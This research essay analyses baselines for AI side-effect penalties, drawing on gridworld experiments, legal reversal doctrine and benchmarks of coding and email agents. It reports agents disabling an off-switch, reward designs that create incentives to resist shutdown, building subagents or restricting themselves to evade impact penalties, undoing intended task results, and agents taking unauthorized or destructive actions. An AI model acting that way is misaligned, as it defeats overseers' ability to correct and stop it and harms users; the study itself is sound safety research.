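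By this standard, an agent hired to drive on the highway has a duty to keep driving safely. Steering is its default, and letting go of the wheel would be the harmful act. An agent that controls a dam's floodgates should likewise be judged against one that opens them before the water reaches the top. Courts reach a similar result when the status quo is an activity and they order someone to continue it.

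Richens and colleagues offer no general method for finding the default, and they regard the freedom to choose one as an advantage. A rival definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) has the same difficulty. It compares the outcome with a default level of utility instead of a default action. In one of the paper's examples, whether Veronica, a rescuer, harms Betty depends on the default utility chosen. This makes sense, since people can agree on every fact about an event and still disagree about what one person owed another.

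After choosing the default, the designer still has to decide how other people would have responded to it. *Counterfactual harm* describes a case where Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Under a simple moving baseline, Alice has done no harm, because Bob would have lost the clubs anyway. The appendix avoids this result by comparing Alice's theft with a world in which she doesn't steal the clubs and Eve, who behaves as she actually did, doesn't steal them either.

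But that remedy is wrong for some other cases. If Eve is about to torture Bob to death and Alice can only spare him by killing him painlessly, what Eve would do is Alice's whole reason for acting, so it belongs in the comparison. A theft that prevents a larger theft and a killing that prevents torture have identical causal diagrams, so no formula can tell them apart from the diagram alone. The designer has to say which effects of the agent's conduct count. For example, an agent that takes the farmers' water should not escape a penalty because a thief was waiting to take the water.

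### OpenAI's guidance for deployed models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. It does not set out a theory of baselines, so the defaults described here are inferences from its guidance.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to "human intent and oversight". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want. Models should also follow relevant social and professional norms.

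This is closer to Shah's expected behaviour than to inaction. An agent managing a reservoir would ask what the engineers wanted and how a competent operator normally behaves, and much of the time the answer would be to keep working the gates. Appealing to professional norms also helps with the problem of low expectations, because an agent could not excuse its carelessness by pointing to a careless predecessor.

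The Spec leaves the model to manage side effects. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, says agents should fill in missing details on their own while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". Under the October version, minimizing harm includes accounting for an action's foreseeable consequences. This resembles Armstrong and Levinstein's decision to leave unpredictable effects out of their penalty, although the Spec relies on the model's judgment instead of a number.

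An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) described the danger of misunderstanding a task, using the example of an assistant that deletes a user's files when asked to clean up the desktop. To prevent this, the assistant should work out which actions depend most on its assumptions about the user's goals and ask questions where appropriate. This is a limited form of Kosoy's delegation, in which the agent continues routine work and hands back the decisions it is most likely to get wrong.

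The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version of the Spec similar to the old in philosophy and practice, but complains that many of its new examples have answers that several considerations already settle, so they teach little about difficult cases. This matters if the Spec is to supply a default, because an agent cannot learn from easy examples what to do when the engineers' wishes conflict with normal practice.

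The new version also includes a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). The principle gives people the authority to stop an agent, but someone still has to decide what stopping involves. Suppose an agent opens a gate at noon to release 2 units of water an hour, and an engineer tells it to stop at two o'clock. If the agent just stops sending commands and the gate stays open, the reservoir will lose another 36 units before staff arrive at eight the next morning, even though the engineer almost certainly wanted the water to stop.

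A developer can decide in advance what counts as doing nothing by giving each task its own stopping procedure, such as closing the gate or parking the car at the side of the road. If an engineer orders something different, the agent can explain what the order will leave unfinished and then follow it. The agent should not keep working merely because stopping carries some risk, since an agent in the middle of a task can nearly always find a risk in leaving it incomplete.

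## Dealing with the agent's own earlier effects

When an agent opens a gate to deliver water and leaves it open, the running water becomes part of the world's current trajectory. If the agent has been told to preserve that trajectory, it will let the water run, even though it opened the gate itself. Telling it to undo its effects instead will make it close the gate, but it may also try to take back the water it was asked to deliver.

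### A leak the agent started

The reservoir from the earlier example starts with 100 units of water, and farmers draw 2 units a day for five days. On day 1 the agent opens a valve to flush a pipe, and the valve leaks 1 unit a day through day 5 unless the agent shuts it. The inaction penalty again depends only on the level on day 5, while the stepwise penalty is the sum of five daily differences.

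| What the agent does | Level on day 5 | Stepwise inaction | Inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the valve open | 85 | 1 | 5 |
| Shuts it on the morning of day 2 | 89 | 2 | 1 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 1 on day 1 for the first unit lost. By day 2 the open valve is part of the baseline. Leaving it open is the same as doing nothing, so the penalty is 0. Shutting it keeps a unit in the reservoir that would otherwise have drained, which counts as a deviation of 1. The agent therefore does better by letting four more units drain.

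If the penalty counts only losses, the repair adds nothing and both totals are 1. The agent then has no reason to either make or avoid the repair, so if the repair took even slight effort, the agent would favour leaving the leak.

Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it doesn't penalize an action more than once or penalize an agent for doing nothing. Both are advantages, but the second also lets the agent ignore a leak it caused earlier.

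### Looking further ahead

The leak is a delayed effect, one that occurs some time after the action that caused it. The usual example is a vase dropped from a tall building. The vase is still intact one step after the agent drops it, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the agent did nothing.

Inaction rollouts are meant to catch such effects. A rollout is a forecast of what happens if the agent does nothing from some point on. The designer runs one forecast from the state after the agent's action and another from the state the agent would have reached by doing nothing, then compares the two. With the valve, the first forecast ends at 85 and the second at 90, so the agent incurs the whole penalty of 5 on day 1. That gives it a much better reason not to open the valve.

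The designer has to decide how far ahead to look. As Krakovna and colleagues explain, Turner and colleagues compare the forecasts at a single later step, which is simple but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues instead use a weighted average over all later steps. If *V(s)* is the value of a state for some purpose, such as reaching another state, its rollout value is

*RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s) + γ·V(I(s)) + γ²·V(I(I(s))) + …]*

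Suppose an intact vase is worth 1, a broken one is worth 0, and a dropped vase breaks after two steps. The rollout value is 1 if the agent never drops the vase and 1 − *γ²* if it does, so the penalty for dropping it is *γ²*. If *γ* is 0.99, the penalty is about 0.98. Comparing only the present states would give a penalty of 0, because the vase is still intact.

But rollouts don't give the agent a reason to repair the leak. On day 2, the forecast with the valve shut ends four units higher than the forecast with it open:

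| What the agent does | Penalty on day 1 | Penalty on day 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the valve open | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Shuts it, if gains and losses both count | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Shuts it, if only losses count | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The agent has already incurred the penalty for the whole leak, and stopping the leak does not reduce that penalty. If the penalty also counts gains, rollouts make the repair look worse than it did before, because they add every unit the repair would save to the penalty.

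Lindner and colleagues make the related criticism that a rollout assumes the agent takes one action and then freezes, so the forecast for an agent that jumps can't include its landing. They suggest forecasting with the agent's actual policy. An agent that planned to shut the valve on day 2 would incur a penalty of only 1 on day 1. This is fairer to agents that clean up after themselves, but it relies on the agent keeping to its plan. If gains count toward the penalty, shutting the valve on day 2 still carries a penalty and leaving it open carries none, so the agent might abandon the plan once day 1 is over.

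### Closing the door and leaving the vase alone

A designer could make the agent repair its leak by going back to the inaction baseline, which compares the reservoir with a world where the valve never opened. But this baseline also encourages the agent to reverse things it was supposed to do.

Krakovna set out the problem in a 2020 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. In one of her examples, an agent has to drive along a straight road where a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. Once the car is moving, doing nothing means coasting through the light and hitting the pedestrian. With stepwise rollouts, the agent is penalized for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, the collision is the default, and braking would probably carry its own penalty. The inaction baseline is a world in which the car never set off, so the agent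 would be penalized for the collision and has a reason to brake.

Braking is a form of offsetting because it cancels the agent's own acceleration. Flo, summarizing the post for the Alignment Newsletter, describes the result as a trade-off: penalizing delayed effects is always desirable, but removing the incentive to offset is desirable only when the effect is part of the objective.

Lindner and colleagues analyse which of its earlier effects an agent should undo. An agent sent to the shops has to open the front door, and if it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase. Opening the door is only a means to the errand, so the agent should close it again. In another example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. The task is meant to save the vase, but the vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so the agent can reduce its penalty by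 putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward.

Krakovna prefers to keep the inaction baseline and change the task reward. Suppose the penalty for the saved vase is 1 at every step. If the agent is rewarded only once, for lifting the vase, it has no reason to keep it safe afterwards. If it instead receives 2 for every step in which the vase is intact, putting the vase back would avoid the penalty of 1 but lose the reward of 2.

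Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

- A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other harm that follows from the finished task.
- Many tasks have no clear finishing point. An agent that runs a reservoir, for example, is never done.
- The agent gains a reason to resist being switched off. In the example, it earns a net 1 per step for as long as it keeps running.

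The third seems the most serious, because it gives a safety measure a dangerous side effect. It is less worrying if the reward depends on the vase and still counts in the agent's calculations after a shutdown, but ordinary rewards stop when the agent is shut down.

If the designer can't change the reward in this way, Krakovna's post suggests restarting the inaction baseline each time the agent earns a reward. The saved vase would then become part of the baseline. This works for the front door, because the agent has time to close it before it reaches the shop. It works less well if the agent earns the reward before it has undone its earlier effects. Suppose the agent completes its delivery on day 1 while its valve is still leaking. The restarted baseline then includes the leak. A rollout at that moment can penalize the agent for the leak, but the agent again gains nothing by shutting the valve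 on day 2.

Lindner and colleagues prefer to start from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent would preserve the effects of reaching the goal and could offset any other effects. The researchers acknowledge that extending this to tasks without a distinct goal is an open problem.

The proposal handles the door and the vase well, but not the reservoir. When the agent delivers water to the factory, its goal is for the factory to have the water, and the effect of achieving that goal is that the machines run. The reservoir level drops because the agent took the water, not because the factory has it. The agent would therefore be free to offset the drop, and the easiest way might be to block the farmers, as in the earlier table. A designer would have to add a rule that the agent may reverse its own actions but may not compensate for them by harming someone else.

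The same condition matters after a repair. An agent that shuts the valve on day 2 still has a penalty of 1 for the unit that leaked out on day 1. It could remove that penalty by withholding a unit that belongs to the farmers.

### Acting through a second agent

An agent can also produce effects by building something that acts for it. Naiff and Goel mention this loophole, and Stuart Armstrong examined it in a series of posts. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, he argues that it defeats every impact penalty that uses a simple stepwise baseline.

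Suppose the agent spends day 1 installing an automatic pump that, starting on day 2, will take 10 units for the factory and block the farmers. The agent does nothing after day 1, so its actual state and its baseline state are identical every day from then on, and its penalty is 0 whatever the pump does.

A commenter replied that this is just another delayed effect. A rollout from day 1 would show the pump at work, so the agent would receive a penalty for installing it. The commenter suggested choosing auxiliary goals that any second agent would be bound to affect. Armstrong answered that this requires a general way to identify a second agent, a problem he thinks is unsolvable. The commenter disagreed, saying the designer only needs to recognize the state before the agent built anything.

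Armstrong's other answer is harder to dismiss. Building a second agent only has to carry a lower penalty than other ways of doing the job, and a clever second agent could act in ways that keep that penalty low. The commenter accepted that the penalties have to be compared.

The loophole is wider if the penalty measures what the first agent can do, as attainable utility preservation does. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* describes a robot that earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. Its penalty depends on how quickly it could get a robot onto a red button. The short route to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot has to take the long route. But it could build a second robot that ignores its orders and send that one along the short route. The first robot stays where it is, no closer to the red button, and incurs no penalty.

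The inaction baseline still has some effect here. If the second robot's short route runs over the red button, the first robot could get it pressed just by waiting, so the first robot's penalty rises as the second approaches. The baseline therefore limits the second robot's actions but not its abilities, which is a much weaker restriction on a machine that might become powerful.

Rollouts may not solve the problem. In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong describes a second agent that restrains itself only while the first agent acts as the forecast assumes, and stops once it detects a difference. A commenter doubted that the second agent could do this for every goal and every length of forecast. Armstrong also limits the claim in a fuller post: if the forecast assumes inaction and the first agent really is inactive, the second has no difference to detect.

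An agent may be able to avoid the penalty without a second machine. *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* describes a robot that blocks itself from moving towards the red button for a while, although it would not have gone there anyway. This lowers its measured power and lets it take the short route. At the reservoir, an agent penalized for being able to drain the lake might delete its own access to the emergency gate, even though someone may later need it to open the gate.

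These tricks work only when the penalty measures the agent's abilities. A penalty on the water level and the farmers' supply counts the water the pump takes as if the agent had taken it directly, as long as the baseline is a world without the pump. Armstrong agrees that a second agent makes no difference when the inaction baseline is combined with this kind of measure. So the inaction baseline handles both the leak and the pump better than the stepwise baseline does, but it still gives the agent an incentive to block the farmers.

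### Courts that order a reversal

Courts also deal with parties who have changed a situation and want it to stay changed. In the Tenth Circuit tea case, Judge McConnell wrote that a court must sometimes order a party that has recently disturbed the status quo to reverse what it did. Such an order "restores, rather than disturbs, the status quo ante", the state of affairs before the change.

A court can sometimes order a party to undo an act it has already completed. In *Porter v. Lee* (1946), a federal price official had sued to stop a landlord from evicting a tenant. The tenant moved out under a court order while the case was pending, and the appeals court ruled the case moot. The Supreme Court disagreed, because a judge could still order the landlord to restore the earlier situation. A federal appeals court applied the same rule to a completed company merger in *Ramsburg v. American Investment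 Company of Illinois* (1956).

A stepwise baseline would treat the empty flat as the new default. These courts use something closer to the inaction baseline, but only for the disputed act. They don't ask how the world would look if the landlord had never existed, or undo everything else he has done since. They also limit when they will order a reversal.

The first limit is that the disturbance must be recent. McConnell wrote about a party that had "recently disturbed" the status quo, and he expected plaintiffs to complain promptly, before defendants came to rely on the new situation.

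Whether an agent should undo its earlier effects also depends on fault. In a 1928 railway case (FindLaw), the Supreme Court said that a court may order restoration when a defendant finishes the disputed act "with notice" of the lawsuit. A defendant who knows about the challenge and carries on has accepted the risk of having to undo the work, which is a stronger reason for reversal than merely having caused a change.

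Other people may have relied on the change by then. When the Seventh Circuit repeated the rule in 1983, in a dispute over a sale involving the federal housing department, it pointed out that the buyer and seller were both defendants and knew about the challenge. This implies that a buyer who didn't know would have a better claim to keep the property, since reversing the sale would harm someone who had done nothing wrong.

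Reversal also causes disruption of its own. McConnell warned that if a court orders a change early and later finds it was mistaken, the parties go through the disruption twice. A court may also stop well short of restoration. In the ballroom litigation, the injunction that Millett and Garcia upheld did not require anyone to rebuild the East Wing, and it exempted all the work below ground, including bunkers and medical facilities.

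### Limits that an agent could follow

None of these decisions concerns AI, and no source here uses their limits to define a baseline, so what follows is an inference. Engineers are already working on how language-model agents can undo their actions, which helps, but much remains to be done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memories, calls rollback the rarest capability and finds that most systems have no way to repair an action based on a corrupted record.

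Recency is the easiest limit to write down, because an agent can keep a dated log of its actions. The log can also keep the agent from repeating those actions after a reset. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns that an agent restored from a saved checkpoint can repeat actions in the outside world unless it has recorded which ones already took effect. Resetting the reservoir agent's memory to day 1 wouldn't put any water back, and the agent might deliver the factory's 10 units again.

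But a fixed cut-off date may be unnecessary. Shutting the valve on the morning of day 2 saves four units, while shutting it on day 4 saves only two. If making the repair is as bad as losing 2.5 units, it is worth making on day 2 or day 3 but not later. If the leak never ended, the repair could be worth making even years later, unless people had come to depend on the water.

Fault probably matters less for an agent than for a defendant in court. Courts consider it because a reversal can be a heavy burden on someone who acted innocently. A designer has no similar reason to spare an agent the work of shutting a valve it opened by accident. The agent has more use for knowing whether anyone authorized the effect. If the engineers authorized flushing the pipe but not the leak it caused, the agent should undo only the leak.

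Other people's reliance on the agent's earlier effects is much harder to deal with, because their plans don't appear in the agent's log. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: the agent has a full record of the earlier state, it can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

Their experiments show why the last condition matters. An agent edited a file, another writer then changed a different paragraph, and the researchers tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

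| Method | Later change in a different paragraph | Later change on the same line |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the whole saved file | Erases the other writer's work | Erases the other writer's work |
| Restore only if nobody has changed the file | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |
| Merge the versions | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the other writer's | Leaves the file alone |

Each result held in all four versions of the file tested. The same problem appeared in a database. Deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later, even though the database then looked the same as it had at the start. Under a penalty based on the starting state, that would count as a perfect repair. The tests were small and the later changes came one at a time, but they show that returning to an earlier state differs from undoing one's own effects.

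Judging how hard an effect would be to reverse requires estimating what the repair would do and deciding what result would be good enough. *Revisable by Design* (2026) has a category for actions that an agent can't reverse exactly but can make up for, leaving the world in an acceptable state. Refilling the reservoir from another source might qualify. Somebody still has to decide what is acceptable, and the farmers may disagree with the agent.

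One way to combine these limits is to leave the agent's unintended effects out of its baseline until the agent repairs them or a person with authority accepts them. The baseline would still include the farmers' withdrawals, the weather and the delivery the factory asked for. On day 2, the agent would compare the reservoir with one whose valve was shut, so it would have a reason to shut the valve. Anything the agent had built, whether a simple pump or an intelligent machine, would count as one of its effects.

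Repairing the leak can be more complicated if someone has come to rely on it, as the village relied on an old leak. If a fish farmer downstream has started filling a pond with the escaping water by day 3, the agent should tell the engineers about both the leak and the pond and let them decide what to do. If they choose to keep the water running, the leak becomes part of the baseline, and the agent should stop trying to repair it.

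## Testing a baseline in experiments with agents

That rule for an agent's own leaks is untested, but researchers have tested the three simpler baselines on simulated agents. They usually build a small world in which one specific failure is possible, train an agent there with an impact penalty, and see whether it commits the failure. The agent sees a reward for its task. The researchers also keep a hidden score, which drops if the agent commits that failure.

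### Sushi, vases and boxes

Krakovna and colleagues ran some of the first tests of this kind on small grids. One of them, the sushi restaurant described earlier, tests for interference. The agent earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. The trip takes the same number of steps whether or not the agent knocks the customer's dish off the conveyor belt, so the task gives it no reason to touch the dish.

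The vase world tests for offsetting. The agent gets a reward of 50 for lifting the vase off the belt, and it could then put the vase back at any time in the rest of the 20-step episode.

Nothing moves by itself in the box world. A box blocks the way to the goal. On the quickest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it will stay for good. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box sideways and could later push it back.

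A score of 1 means that the agent behaved as the designers wanted, and 0 means that it committed the failure. These are the results for relative reachability with discounting, averaged over 20 runs:

| Baseline | Sushi (interference) | Vase (offsetting) | Box (irreversible damage) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty at all | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Starting state | 0 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| Inaction | Close to 1 | 0 | Close to 1 |
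| Stepwise inaction | Close to 1 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |

The agent with the starting-state baseline took the customer's food off the belt. The agent with the inaction baseline saved the vase, collected its reward, and then put it back where it would break. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 300, and reported the best result, so a poorly chosen weight probably doesn't explain either failure.

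The agent with no penalty did well in the sushi and vase worlds because those worlds test for harm that a penalty can cause. Only the box world shows a benefit from a penalty. A designer needs both kinds of test, since a penalty that did nothing would still do well in the sushi world.

One penalty passed the sushi test for roughly that reason. It measured only whether the agent could return to the starting state, which was impossible whatever the agent did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and gave the agent no reason to prefer one action over another. The same measure failed in the box world with every baseline.

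### An off-switch and a delayed effect

For *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues built five worlds, including one to test for delayed effects. In that world, the agent will be switched off after two steps unless it disables the switch. It can't reach its goal before then, and the designers want it to accept the shutdown.

Under a simple stepwise baseline, disabling the off-switch differs little from doing nothing. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 per step, with the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used. Disabling the switch now gives a value of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If the agent does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so doing nothing has a value of 0.996 × 250 = 249, and the deviation is only 1. An inaction rollout continues the forecast until the agent has been switched off, when the value is 0, and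 the deviation is then about 250.

The other worlds contain a crate that can get stuck in a corner, a person pacing back and forth, a pallet on its way to a worker, and a vase on a belt. All the penalties below use attainable utility:

| Baseline | Crate | Pacing person | Pallet (interference) | Vase (offsetting) | Off-switch (delay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty at all | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes | Fails |
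| Starting state | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Inaction | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Stepwise inaction, one step ahead | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The one-step agent also learned by trial and error, while the agents with the other three penalties planned using a perfect model of their world. Another version, which used rollouts but penalized only losses of ability, disabled the off-switch. This supports the earlier argument for penalizing gains too.

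Only the stepwise baseline with rollouts passes the tests in all five worlds, but none of them requires the agent to repair something it has already damaged. The valve example in the previous section suggests that this baseline would fail such a test.

### When someone needs help

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, tested for a failure that the earlier grids left out. Their scenario comes from an old Chinese story in which a boy, Sima Guang, smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. Their agent earns a reward for reaching a goal quickly and can smash any vat it is next to. They penalized side effects relative to a stepwise inaction baseline and counted only losses.

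In one layout, a vat with a person inside stands on the shortest route. An agent with no penalty freed the person in 98.7% of episodes, but only because smashing the vat saved time. When Tong and colleagues added the side-effect penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. They then added a reward for improving other people's situations, and the rate rose to 99.8%. In a similar layout where nobody was inside the vat, the agent still left 99.2% of vats intact.

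Under the stepwise baseline, a person staying trapped counts as no change, and so does water continuing to leak from a stuck valve. But the vats and the people in this world never move, so a starting-state baseline would probably have produced the same result. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the limits of impact penalties than about which baseline to choose.

### A world that changes by itself

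The moving objects in these grids follow fixed paths. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a much less predictable world from Conway's Game of Life, in which every square of a grid is either alive or dead. A dead square comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive. A living square survives only if two or three of its neighbours are alive. These rules can produce patterns that stay still, repeat, travel or grow chaotically.

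The agent walks through this world adding and removing life. Its task is either to build patterns in marked places or to clear away red ones. The board also contains fragile green patterns that don't affect the agent's reward, and some boards have spawners that keep producing yellow cells at random. The hidden score measures how much the agent disturbed the green and yellow patterns compared with a world in which it never acted.

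Randomness makes that comparison difficult. Suppose a square near a spawner is alive half the time. One snapshot of the agent's world and one of the undisturbed world will differ at that square half the time, even if the agent never went near it. Wainwright and Eckersley therefore let both worlds run for another 1,000 steps after the episode and record how often each square is alive. The square near the spawner has a frequency of about 0.5 in both. The score is the amount of life that would have to move, weighted by distance, to turn one set of frequencies into the other.

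With 1,000 samples, noise still gives an untouched random pattern a score of about 10% of its size. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving it would take 4,000 samples.

The method also needs a lot of computation. After an episode of 1,000 steps, the scorer has to simulate 1,000 more in the agent's world and 2,000 in the undisturbed copy. That is practical once per episode, but to use the score as a penalty during training, a designer would need it after every action. Simulating the agent's world alone would then take 1,000 extra steps per action, or a million per episode.

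Wainwright and Eckersley use this score only for testing. They also worry that an agent trained on it would learn to pass their test without learning to avoid side effects in general. For training, they tried a cheap starting-state penalty that subtracts a fixed amount for every changed cell. These are the results for clearing red patterns on boards with spawners:

| Penalty weight | Task completed | Steps taken | Green disturbance | Yellow disturbance |
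|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 29% | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 1% | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

With no penalty, the agent's disturbance of the yellow patterns was close to the smallest amount measurable above the noise. With a penalty weight of 0.5, it still did most of its task but stayed on the board for nearly the whole episode, because new yellow cells kept appearing and the penalty rewarded it for destroying them. This is another case of interference. At the highest weight, the agent achieved almost nothing.

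The same penalty was moderately useful on boards without spawners. A weight of 1 reduced the green disturbance from 0.27 to 0.19, while the share of the task completed fell from 76% to 70%.

In 2020, Turner and colleagues tried attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, with a stepwise baseline and a single auxiliary goal that they generated from random exploration. They compared it with an agent that had no penalty and with one that had a starting-state penalty:

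| Task | Side effects with attainable utility, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Agent with the starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building, no spawners, few green patterns | 28% | Also few side effects, but less reward |
| Clearing, no spawners | About 75% | Far fewer side effects, but less reward |
| Building, no spawners, more green patterns | 63% | Fewer side effects, but less reward |
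| Building, with spawners | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

On the boards with spawners, the attainable-utility agent also earned 111% of the unpenalized agent's reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to make the task easier to learn.

The starting-state penalty works well when the world is static but fails badly when it changes, as the algebra of fixed and moving baselines predicts. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the baseline, because the two penalties also measure deviation differently. One counts changed cells, while the other tracks how well the agent could pursue another goal. A cleaner experiment would keep attainable utility as the measure and change only the baseline, as in the experiments on the five small grids.

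### Side effects in real software

Language-model agents already work with files, databases and email, so researchers can look for side effects there. Most recent benchmarks give existing agents ordinary tasks and check what else changed, rather than training an agent with a penalty. The baseline is therefore part of the scorer instead of the reward.

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give agents tasks such as tidying a folder. One folder contains two junk files, some project files and an old-looking file that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. The scorer compares the files before and after the run, keeps a log of the agent's actions, and checks both against what the user authorized. The log is necessary because some actions, such as reading a private key, don't change any files.

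Before accepting a scenario, Qu and colleagues run three scripted agents through it, one cautious, one moderate and one reckless. They keep the scenario only if the reckless agent triggers traps that the cautious one avoids. This check automates the principle behind the grids by confirming that the failure is both possible and avoidable.

They also found that the wording of a task can hide the failure. When the instructions spelled out what the user had authorized, the coding agent Claude Code overstepped in 0.0% of runs. Without that statement, the rate in the same scenarios rose to 17.1%. The lower figure seems to measure how well the agent follows a list of permissions, which few users write. *SNARE* (2026) reports overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks, though its method searches for scenarios that provoke such behaviour.

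*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Its scorer lists every change the agent made, removes the ones the user authorized and a few necessary bookkeeping changes, and counts whatever is left:

*unauthorized changes = changes made − changes allowed*

Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The latter would have looked flawless in a test of task success alone. Many of the changes came from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward "the Q3 Plan email" when there were two. Without those tasks, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorized change. The scoring method still applies, though the rates may be out of date because developers have since released newer models.

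*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) uses a fixed baseline for coding agents. It compares the project's files after the run with the original copy and flags any that the agent created, changed or deleted without being asked.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, come closest to the legal idea of irreparable harm. They ran 9,468 trials with small models on nine database systems. After each mistake, they tried to recover the data with the system's own tools, and they counted only the losses that remained. On Apache Cassandra, which by default saves a snapshot before deleting a table, no protected records were permanently lost in 432 trials. On MySQL and SQLite, 15% of trials ended in permanent loss. Part of MySQL's figure is due to the experiment's setup, which purged a log that might have helped recover data.

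The results also depended on what the scorer counted. In more than half of the trials with a permanent loss, the agent had deleted only a backup copy of one table. If only losses of original records count, MySQL's rate falls from 15% to 7%. Even with a fixed baseline that everyone can inspect, somebody has to decide which losses matter.

### When other people change things too

Comparing files before and after works as long as only the agent changes them, but in many real projects people change them too. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) analysed records of people working with coding agents and found that users had changed the project themselves in 59.0% of sessions.

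Tan and colleagues tested this by having a simulated user edit the code in the middle of a task. Each edit looked plausible but conflicted with the repair the agent had to make. Across nine models, the share of tasks solved fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points, with drops ranging from 1.3 to 16.5 points. In 63.3% of failed runs, the agent had kept the user's conflicting code.

In the test by Tan and colleagues, an agent often failed if it kept a user's edit, but OpenAI trained one of its models to keep such edits. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company's coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits during a task. OpenAI therefore trained the new model with a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them.

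Both choices are reasonable, because a user's edit can be a decision or a mistake. If the engineers at the reservoir move a gate while the agent is working, the agent shouldn't automatically move it back, but it shouldn't assume that they meant to flood the road either. OpenAI also added instructions for the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing, which is probably the best approach when the user is available.

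An agent can only respect other people's changes if it notices them. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) changes a record after the agent has read it, then judges the agent against the record as it stands when the agent commits to a decision. In one task, a clinic appointment moves to a different location while the agent is booking it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 attempts without help, 2 of 16 with a reminder to check the source, and 15 of 16 when the page showed the new location. In an insurance task, the same model checked again unprompted and succeeded in all 10 attempts. So an agent that handles a moving baseline well in one program may work from an outdated state in another.

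Scorers also have to avoid blaming the agent for what others did. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a judge reads the record of a session that an agent took over partway through. The judge considers what changes a reasonable user would expect and ignores any mess that the user or earlier tools left behind. This resembles Shah's proposal to measure impact against expected behaviour.

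The scorers would treat somebody else's change quite differently. The last column is an inference from how each one works:

| Benchmark | What the scorer compares the result with | If somebody else changes something |
|---|---|---|
| *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* | The original files | The agent could get the blame |
| Kaya and colleagues | The protected records before the trial | The agent could get the blame |
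| Qu and colleagues | The original files and the authorized actions | The action log could show who did it |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | The list of authorized changes | It doesn't count, because the agent didn't make it |
| *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* | The changes a reasonable user would expect | The judge ignores it |
| Kadu and colleagues | The records when the agent commits | The agent has to act on it |

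Logging the agent's own actions removes much of the need to predict what would have happened without the agent. If the log shows that the agent deleted a file, nobody has to work out whether the file would have disappeared anyway. But a log shows only direct effects. At the reservoir, it would record that the agent opened a gate but not that the farmers panicked and drew more water.

### Conditions that these tests take for granted

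The grid experiments and SafeLife rely on a simulator that can replay the world without the agent. A real reservoir can't be replayed, so a designer might use a model to predict what would happen without the agent. *CTE-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether models can predict how a running program will respond after a change to its code or stored data. Each of the 255 scenarios requires predicting 40 future responses. The models tracked the change mainly when they were given the correct earlier responses, and otherwise their errors compounded. A forecast of the world without the agent could never be corrected in this way.

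Doing nothing is also easy to define in these tests. In the grids, the agent stays where it is, and in an office task it sends no email. None of these agents controls anything like a moving car or a floodgate, where stopping is dangerous.

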